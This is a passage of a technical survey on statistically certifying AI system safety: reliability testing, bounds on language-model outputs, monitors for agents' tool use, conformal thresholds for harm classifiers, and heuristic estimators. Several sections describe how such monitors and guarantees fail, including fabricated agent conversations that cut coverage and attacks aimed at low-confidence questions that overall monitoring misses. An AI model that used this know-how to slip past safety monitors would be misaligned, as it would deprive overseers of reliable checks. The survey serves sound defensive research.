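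A developer's good record doesn't help much either. If all ten systems produced by a development method met the target, an assessor who started with no knowledge of the method should still give the next system about an 8% chance of missing the target. Combining this record with a failure-free test of the new system gives more confidence than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is not dramatic.

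Very reliable systems can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime per year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know before a system is used that it will be this reliable.

The argument applies to AI models with one change. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly, because testing can establish very low failure rates for them. A language model's developer can run many copies in parallel, so ten million tests may be feasible. However, Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The required failure rate also gets lower as the model is used more. To expect less than one failure in a billion requests, the developer needs a failure rate below 1 in a billion,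 and showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion tests without a failure. A developer who can't run that many needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the model's internals.

### The worst prior an assessor can't rule out

Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can defend only part of a prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

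The reasoner gave a 50% probability to "never fails" and spread the rest uniformly over all possible failure rates. After the model passed 10,000 tests, the reasoner was 99.99% sure that it would survive ten million uses. If the 50% is defensible but the uniform spread is not, the worst prior for survival puts the other 50% on a failure rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. A model with that rate passes 10,000 tests more than 99% of the time and almost certainly fails within ten million uses. Under this prior, passing the tests raises the chance of survival only from about 50% to 50.2%. The reasoner became so confident because the uniform spread puts nearly all of its weight on failure rates high enough for 10,000 tests to detect.

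Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. In their version, the assessor begins with confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some engineering target ε, and wants to show that it is at most a less strict bound *b*. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*. The confidence that the assessor can claim is then

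θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case confidence in that claim is about 96%. Without the prior, it would take about 30,000 clean tests to reach 95% confidence in the classical sense. But if the claimed bound *b* is stricter than the engineering target ε (here 1 in 100,000), the worst-case confidence is zero however many tests the model passes, because a prior that fits the assessor's beliefs can put all of its weight above *b*.

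The worst prior depends on the claim being assessed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derived the worst-case probability of surviving the next *m* uses when the prior specifies only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of several intervals. With the same 90% belief and 10,000 clean tests, their formula gives an 88% chance of surviving another 10,000 uses. The worst prior for this claim places the doubtful 10% at a failure rate of about 8 in 100,000, rather than just above 1 in 10,000, because that rate lowers the chance of survival the most. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe conservatism as relative rather than absolute. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who choose a prior because it looks cautious can end up too optimistic.

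The result holds for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but the assessor still has to estimate θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to have no safety faults after long operation. Choosing which systems count as similar raises the reference-class problem again. The usual version of the method also assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the method to dependent tests and lets the assessor include doubt about independence in the calculation.

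### Calculating a bound instead of sampling

All of these methods detect failures by waiting for them to occur, so an unlucky sample can mislead the assessor. An assessor who has a probabilistic model of the system can sometimes calculate a sound bound on the probability of failure that doesn't depend on which samples are drawn.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) gives a method for computing an upper limit on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, for small neural-network controllers whose commands sometimes fail to execute. The algorithm groups the system's possible states into boxes and follows each box through the controller and a model of the environment. Where different states in a box could lead to different outcomes, it assumes the worst, so the limit holds for every starting state in the box. The limit depends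 on the equations for the environment and on the fault probabilities. Bacci and Parker take both as known, but in practice engineers would have to estimate the fault probabilities from data.

A language model is well suited to this kind of calculation because each forward pass, or run of the network, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies some property. A deterministic program, which the paper calls an oracle, decides whether each complete response satisfies it.

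BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, starting from the empty response. At first it knows nothing, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0 and 1. It then repeats two steps:

1. It selects the most probable sequence that it has not yet dealt with.
2. If the sequence is a complete response, the oracle accepts or rejects it. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs one forward pass and adds every possible next token as a new branch.

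The lower bound is the total probability of the responses the oracle has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected.

Suppose the first forward pass gives token A a probability of 70%, token B 20% and all other tokens 10% between them. BEAVER expands A, and the model stops there 90% of the time, so the response "A" has a probability of 63%. The oracle accepts it, and the lower bound rises to 63%. BEAVER then expands B, and the model stops there 80% of the time, so the response "B" has a probability of 16%. The oracle rejects it, and the upper bound falls to 84%. After three forward passes, the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 63% and 84%. The remaining 21% belongs to responses that BEAVER has not examined, and the bounds hold whether those are all acceptable or all unacceptable. The bounds also hold after every forward pass, because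 the probabilities of all the branches always add up to 1, so a user can stop at any point.

BEAVER expands the most probable incomplete sequence first and continues until no unexamined sequence has a probability above a tolerance the user sets. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can reach the tolerance by expanding fewer sequences, because any such method has to expand every incomplete sequence above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. But a small tolerance does not guarantee a narrow gap between the bounds, because thousands of improbable sequences can add up to a large probability.

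They tested five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was certainly below 90%, safe if it was certainly at least 90%, and open if the bounds did not settle the matter. For two of the tasks, the numbers of prompts in each category were:

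| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's performance on one task is weak evidence about its performance on the other. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but about as many as Gemma for insecure code. Wadhwa and colleagues also ran a baseline that samples responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many prompts as risky as the baseline did on insecure code and 7.6 times as many on toxicity, with fewer forward passes. The baseline's bounds are also sound, but it has to generate a full response each time, and repeated responses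 don't tighten the bounds. On the privacy task, where responses were short, the two methods classified prompts similarly, but the baseline needed 13 times as many forward passes.

BEAVER is much better at showing that a model is risky than that it is safe. Nearly half of the insecure-code results were inconclusive, and for Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average lower and upper bounds were 68% and 91%. Ordinary sampling can give a tighter bound for a well-behaved prompt. The maximum budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to sample about 78 full-length responses. If all of them were acceptable, the 95% confidence upper bound on the probability of a violation would be 3.8%. Unlike BEAVER's bounds, this one could be wrong by chance. But to show that the probability of a violation is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to examine and accept responses with a total probability above 99.9999%.

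The guarantee covers every response to one prompt, given fixed weights, sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities and a cap on length. The cap was 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others, and the computation required grows quickly with length. The oracle only estimates whether a response is harmful. For toxicity, it was a learned classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, and for code it was a set of pattern-matching rules. The bounds therefore apply to the probability that the oracle flags a response, which is not quite the probability of harm.

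Wadhwa and colleagues returned to sampling to extend their results beyond individual prompts. They treated the 300 prompts as random draws from a larger collection and applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number certified as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models. The minimum for insecure code is 27%. This step adds the assumption that the collection resembles the prompts users will send. If BEAVER had certified all 300 prompts as safe, the same method would show only that at most about 1% of the collection is not safe.

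### Agents that use unreliable tools

An AI agent may run many tools in one task, and each tool can fail. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. The monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action would break a security policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

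An engineer runs each tool on labelled examples and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to bound its failure rate. The policy specifies how each command affects sensitive data. For example, a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, and a redacted file remains sensitive if the redaction fails. The monitor applies these rules to everything the agent has done.

In their example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 90%, file B is sensitive with probability 20%, and redaction fails 10% of the time. Sensitive data leaks if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and its redaction fails. If all three events are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. But redaction might fail only when file A is sensitive, which raises the probability that A remains sensitive after redaction from 9%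 to 10%. If file B is also sensitive only when A's redaction works, the probability of a leak is 30%. This is the highest probability consistent with the three figures. A monitor that uses it and blocks anything at or above 30% would stop the agent, while one that used the same threshold but assumed independence would not.

The difference can be much larger. When an agent redacts a file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time, the chance that both attempts fail is 1% if the failures are independent, but 10% if the tool always misses the same data.

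Finding the exact worst case takes time that grows exponentially with the number of facts involved. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks only the probabilities of individual facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case. An engineer who believes that two failures are independent, or that they tend to occur together, can add this as a constraint, which often lowers the bound. If the engineer is wrong, the bound may be too low.

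On two benchmarks of agent behaviour, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. A method that sampled outcomes as if they were independent caught only 60% to 70% of the violations on one benchmark, partly because it also drew each probability at random from its allowed range. When the researchers used the top of each range instead, it caught 83% to 96%. The researchers generated the failure probabilities at random and judged each method against the exact worst case, so the results show that the approximation is accurate but do not measure how much data a real agent would leak.

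The theorem covers every joint distribution that fits the stated failure rates and correlations, but the failure rates are estimates that each hold only with a stated confidence. If each of ten tools has a 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 50% if the tests of different tools are related. Setting each bound at 99.5% confidence reduces that chance to at most 5%.

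Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't influence when tools fail, though the attacker may know the tools, the policy and the failure rates. They suggest this could be justified if the tools received only inputs from trusted sources or were robust to anything the attacker might do, but they leave checking the assumption to others. It matters because a detector that misses 1% of sensitive text in a test set may miss all of the text that an attacker has written to get past it, and testing on more ordinary documents wouldn't reveal this.

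When a long run merges many files, the worst-case bound can rise to 100% even if each individual probability is small. The monitor then has to block everything or ask a person. Agents also write their own scripts, and nobody can specify in advance how every script will handle sensitive data.

### Certified robot policies

Verifying a robot also requires a model of its physical environment. Cleaveland and colleagues studied a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculated a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the detection rate in each. A verification program then found the range of collision probabilities consistent with those intervals. Because the detection rate can also vary within a bin, they widened each confidence interval by an amount taken from a fitted logistic curve. Their theorem assumes that this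 amount is large enough, so its guarantee depends on an estimate from the same data. In one of their two case studies, they defined the true detection rate as a logistic curve, which makes that assumption easy to satisfy.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, verify only the small network that chooses the robot's actions. This network has two layers of 32 units and receives readings from safety sensors, along with a short list of numbers from a large model that interprets images and instructions. A verifier looks for regions of the small network's inputs where it never chooses an unsafe action, whatever the large model sends. In simulation, these regions made up between 79% and 99% of the possible inputs. Outside them, a separate program checks each action and replaces it if necessary.

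The verifier finds these regions partly by sampling, so the certificate is statistical. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. That is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's operating time. If the robot encountered unsafe inputs 100 times as often as it would under a uniform distribution, the policy with the 79% certificate could behave unsafely up to about 40% of the time. Corsi and colleagues include this factor in their theorem, but an assessor has to estimate it from the robot's behaviour. The guarantee also requires calibrated sensors and covers only dangers they can measure.

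They also ran a version of the system, without retraining it, on a real robot for 18 episodes. The robot had no collisions, but it collided in 28% of episodes when they turned off the program that replaces unsafe actions. By the formula for tests without a failure, 18 episodes without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the robot would collide in at most 15% of episodes.

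## What does a conformal guarantee cover?

Testing measures a system's current failure rate. In conformal prediction, a developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and then sets a threshold to achieve it. Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed the method in the late 1990s. It works with any model, however poor, and needs no prior. Its one assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable.

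The output is a set of answers. The guarantee is that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the developer chose. This probability is known as coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the steps of split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. For a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, they are:

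1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's output badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
2. Collect *n* calibration questions that the model did not see in training, and compute the score of the correct answer to each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
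4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The threshold is the *k*th lowest of the *n* calibration scores, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. If these scores and the score of the new question's correct answer are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The set contains the correct answer exactly when that rank is *k* or lower, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1). This is at least 1 − α because *k* is rounded up, and ties can only raise it. With 999 calibration questions, α = 1% and no ties, the threshold is the 990th lowest score and coverage is exactly 99%.

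The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is, but the size of the sets does. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of the possible answers, just large enough to reach the promised coverage. For a question with four options and a 99% target, the set would nearly always contain all four, so the guarantee would hold but the set would not help anyone choose between them.

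### Luck in the calibration set

The 99% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. A developer usually calibrates once and then keeps the threshold, so the coverage of that threshold matters more. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the distribution of this coverage across calibration sets, for independent cases without ties. With 999 calibration cases and α = 1%, the distribution is Beta(990, 10), which has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. Coverage is below 99% for about 46% of calibration sets and below 98.5% for about 7%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution.

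A developer who wants more protection can use a higher threshold. Using the 995th score instead of the 990th gives coverage of at least 99% for about 97% of calibration sets. This stronger guarantee requires the cases to be independent, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores are typical of later ones.

Very small error rates require very large calibration sets. The position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ is within the list only if *n* is at least 1/α − 1, so an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every answer. With 999,999, the threshold is the highest score, and the true miss rate exceeds one in a million for about 37% of calibration sets. It exceeds three in a million for about 5% of them, which matches the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after a million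 tests without a failure.

### Setting the threshold of a harm classifier

Many developers run a classifier that scores each language model response for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and block the response if its score reaches a threshold. To miss at most 1% of harmful responses on average, a developer could collect 999 responses that people have judged harmful and set the threshold at their tenth-lowest score. By the same ranking argument, a new harmful response scores below this threshold with probability 10/1,000.

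Some misses matter more than others. Conformal risk control replaces "missed or not missed" with a loss between 0 and 1, which could be the severity of a harmful response if it gets through and 0 if the classifier blocks it. The developer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the new case, whose loss could be as high as 1. With 999 cases and α = 1%, the total loss can be at most 9, which is nine misses with a loss of 1 or eighteen with a loss of 0.5. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that split conformal prediction is equivalent to this rule with a loss of 1 for every miss.

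The rule requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The number of harmful responses released meets this requirement, but the harmful share of released responses may not. A stricter threshold also blocks safe responses, and if it blocks enough of them, the harmful share rises.

Learn then Test can handle such cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide when a language model should answer and when it should abstain, and the same procedure suits a harm classifier. The developer lists candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive, without looking at the data reserved for testing them. The developer then goes through the list in order, computing the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the harmful share of released responses at each threshold, and stops at the first threshold whose bound is above the target. The developer uses the last threshold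 that passed, or releases nothing if none did.

Suppose the target is 1% and the confidence level is 95%. The strictest threshold releases 2,000 responses, 8 of them harmful. The next releases 3,000, 18 of them harmful, and a third releases 3,500, 28 of them harmful. The upper bounds on the true harmful share are about 0.7%, 0.9% and 1.1%, so the developer uses the second threshold. The third fails even though only 0.8% of its released responses were harmful, because the sample is too small to rule out a true share above 1%.

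Testing several thresholds usually raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, but the fixed order prevents this. The developer can end up with a threshold whose true share is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The guarantee therefore holds for at least 95% of calibration sets, while conformal risk control limits only the average over calibration sets.

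### An average over inputs

A 99% coverage guarantee can hold even when the prediction set fails on every input of some type. If one input in a hundred is dangerous, and the prediction set misses the correct answer on all the dangerous inputs and no others, coverage is still 99%. A million uses would produce about 10,000 misses, all on dangerous inputs, and coverage would be zero for a user who sent only those inputs.

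Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is the average over all inputs. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is the coverage for a given input or kind of input. A 99% guarantee for every individual input would be far more useful, but work by Vovk and by Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that no informative method can give one without further assumptions about the data.

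Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a version for inputs so varied that no single input has a positive probability. Any method that achieves 99% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must include each possible answer at least 99% of the time. A developer could do as well by ignoring the data and returning every answer 99% of the time and none otherwise.

To see why, pick any input and any answer to it, however absurd. Imagine a slightly different world in which, with some tiny probability, the next case is that input and the absurd answer is correct. The input now has a positive probability, and the absurd answer is almost always the right one for it, so the method has to include that answer at least 99% of the time. But if the probability is tiny enough, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds. The method's output depends only on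 that data and the input, so it has to include the absurd answer in the original world too.

The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because text is discrete. This hardly helps in practice, since a long prompt almost never occurs twice. If a developer computed a separate threshold for each prompt, nearly all prompts would have no calibration cases, and for those the method would return every possible answer.

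If there are only a modest number of groups, the developer can compute a separate threshold for each one from that group's calibration cases alone. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group. With α = 1%, each group needs at least 99 cases. A sample of 999 would contain only about 10 inputs of the dangerous type, so the developer would have to enlarge the sample to about 9,900 or collect dangerous inputs deliberately. As with multicalibration, someone has to know in advance that the type matters and be able to recognise it in a new input.

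### How exchangeability fails for language models

A conformal threshold is a cut-off on the model's scores, so anything that changes the scores after calibration can break the guarantee, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) varies two settings that operators often change. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour its top choices. The paper tests eight small models on four benchmarks, with twelve combinations of the two settings and a target of 90%.

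The table gives average coverage over the eight models on three of the benchmarks. The deployed model always runs at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The "mismatched" columns are for calibration under each of the other eleven combinations of precision and temperature.

| Benchmark | Same settings | Mismatched, mean | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
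| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A small example shows how temperature can do this. Suppose a model slightly prefers a wrong answer to the correct one, which it gives a probability of 38% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct answer's probability falls to 12%. If the threshold keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%, lowering the temperature removes the correct answer from the set. The size of the effect is hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, mean coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, and Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory of which changes will cause a loss of coverage.

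The text around a question can also change the scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions that each model answered alone. They then showed each model a fabricated conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other agents agreed on the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. The larger 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did little better, falling to 63%.

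Coverage fell more on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities. On the tenth of questions where this predictor was least confident but still usually covered the correct answer, pressure from the other agents reduced coverage from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker can exploit this without knowing the correct answers. In one test, the attacker targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator who monitored the overall figure might not have noticed.

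A change of subject between calibration and testing is a more familiar problem. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated 16 open models on one subject of a multiple-choice benchmark and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model had coverage well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half.

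Learn then Test depends on the same assumption. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%, with 90% confidence, and tested them under shifted conditions. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. A 90% guarantee would allow about 3 such results even without a shift, so this is a fairly mild failure. When a system answered only if its conformal set contained a single option, its error rate exceeded 10% in 9 to 14 of the 27 tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conformal sets, which control how often the set contains the correct answer rather than the error rate among answered questions. Saeed and colleagues tuned their risk score and thresholds partly on examples of other shifts, and they state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

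### Repairs and their assumptions

If the developer knows which settings the operator might use, a simple repair is to calibrate separately under each combination and use the highest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser did this for the twelve combinations, which restored coverage for nearly every model and benchmark but made the sets larger. This repair requires the deployed combination to be one of the twelve. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve works only if the deployed system uses them in the same proportions. When the deployed settings were fixed, pooling gave only 69% coverage on MMLU-Pro.

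When the mix of inputs changes, the developer can reweight the calibration cases, a method that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each case's weight is the frequency of its kind of input in deployment divided by the frequency in calibration. If coding questions rise from 10% of inputs to 50%, each coding case counts five times and each other case about 0.56 times. The guarantee then holds if these ratios are correct and the correct answers depend on the inputs as they did in calibration. If a new input is of a kind that was very rare in calibration, its weight is so large that the method returns every possible answer.

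Reweighting could not have helped in Hu and Su's experiment because the questions were the same before and after the attack, so every ratio was 1. A developer could count the conversation as part of the input, but the attacker writes it and can change it in response to any estimate of the ratios. Recalibrating on questions with the misleading conversations restored overall coverage to 90%, and raised it to 84% on the questions where it had fallen to 47%. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This repair assumes the defender can anticipate the attack well enough to collect examples of it.

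Developers rarely know the ratios either. They usually estimate them by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found that this can fail without warning. For three of four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration case received the same minimum weight and the threshold barely changed. On a set of public jailbreak prompts, compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios raised coverage from 56% to 89% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 90% for ShieldGemma. However, Leong calibrated only on harmless prompts and labelled all the later ones harmful, so the correct label changed along with the inputs, and the theory behind reweighting doesn't cover that.

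Lin and colleagues also estimated the ratios from compressed representations of the prompts, and limited the weight of the new case to keep the sets from growing to include everything. Median coverage improved for all 16 models, with modestly larger sets. They proved that coverage falls short of the target by at most a weighted sum of distances, where each distance measures how much swapping one calibration score with the new score changes the joint distribution of scores. The shortfall is small if prompts with similar representations have similar score distributions. Checking this directly would require correct answers from the new subject, and the method is meant to work without them.

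Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, does not assume exchangeability at all. The developer adjusts the working error rate after each case *t*:

α₍ₜ₊₁₎ = α₍ₜ₎ + γ(α − miss₍ₜ₎).

Here miss₍ₜ₎ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it slightly. When the working rate drops below zero, the set includes everything and cannot miss, so the rate never drifts far outside 0 to 1. If the working rate starts at α, adding up the adjustments shows that the miss rate after *T* cases differs from α by at most (1 − α + γ)/(γ*T*). With α = 1% and γ = 0.01, the difference is at most one percentage point after 10,000 cases, even if an adversary chooses every case.

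The new requirement is that someone has to find out the correct answer after each case, and Leong notes that in production safety systems such labels typically do not arrive in real time. The guarantee is also an average over time, so all the misses could still fall on dangerous inputs. And because the method adapts by making mistakes, it is better suited to errors that people can observe and tolerate than to catastrophes.

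Without labels, an operator can still watch for changes in the scores. Leong's monitor compared the last 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, and each run had 500 ordinary prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. When it used the last 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

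These were favourable conditions, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were not. In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor detected shifted prompts 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. A method that accumulates small deviations could detect a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts. The false alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from five different sources.

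Monitors also differ in which shifts they can detect. Saeed and colleagues found that a test on the frequencies of a model's predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each class was, while monitors based on confidence or on internal representations missed them. An operator who relies on a monitor assumes that a dangerous change will alter what it measures. If a new kind of harmful prompt gets the same scores as harmless ones, a monitor of scores alone will not detect it.

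## Can reasoning short of proof follow strict rules?

Test results and conformal thresholds support conclusions about new cases only if those cases resemble the old ones. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity without that assumption, by reasoning from its definition. This kind of reasoning, called a heuristic argument, derives an estimate step by step, as a proof derives a theorem, but some of its steps rely on default assumptions that further argument can overturn. Proofs follow rules so strict that a computer can check whether a proof is valid. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether heuristic arguments could follow rules of the same kind.

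### The presumption of independence

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" studies the default assumption that two facts are independent until someone finds a connection between them. Its main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. Calculating how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is extremely hard, so one presumes the two events are independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln *x*)². Adding this up for every *x* below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

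Further arguments revise the estimate. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. If divisibility by 3 were independent for the two numbers, the chance that 3 divides neither would be 4/9, but it is 1/3, so the estimate shrinks by a quarter. Corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring the combined factor to about 1.32 and the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

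Some revisions are much larger. The same reasoning applied to *x* and *x* + 1 gives probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of the two numbers is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain that the probability in a heuristic argument covers only chance, not the possibility that someone will notice a connection. The argument also gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The conjecture is still unproved, although Mackenzie reports in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (2026) that AI has improved on the best partial result.

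Fermat's last theorem shows how hard it is to tell from an initial estimate whether further arguments will overturn it. For the equation *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ = *c*⁴, the simplest heuristic argument gives a 2.8% chance that a solution in positive whole numbers exists. Checking the case *a* = 6 lowers this to 2.3%, and three further arguments move it to 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For cubes, the same heuristic argument gives a 100% chance, but one further argument reduces it to zero. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so without a small solution there can be none.

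Arguments short of proof are available for a wide range of questions. Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find an argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard for identifying bad ones.

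### A program that takes arguments as input

A heuristic estimator, written G(*Y* | π), is a program that takes a mathematical quantity *Y* and a list of arguments π, and outputs a best estimate of *Y*. It resembles a proof checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and outputs "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". Neither program has to find the arguments itself. But a heuristic estimator always outputs a number, even when π is empty, and it has to combine arguments that support different estimates. A proof checker doesn't have to do this because a single valid proof settles the question.

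*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also compares the estimator to a conditional expectation. The conditional expectation E[*Y* | *A*] is the average of a random quantity *Y* over the outcomes in which *A* happens. G(*Y* | π) is the estimate of someone who has done only the calculations in π. Here *Y* isn't random, and it is uncertain only because nobody has finished the calculation.

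One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

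### What rules should the estimator obey?

Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant: G(*c* | π) = *c*.
- Estimates add up: G(*aX* + *bY* | π) = *a*G(*X* | π) + *b*G(*Y* | π).
- Anyone with a proof that *Y* is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments are on the list.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
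- Repeating or reordering the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- If π gives no reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, then G(*XY* | π) = G(*X* | π)G(*Y* | π).

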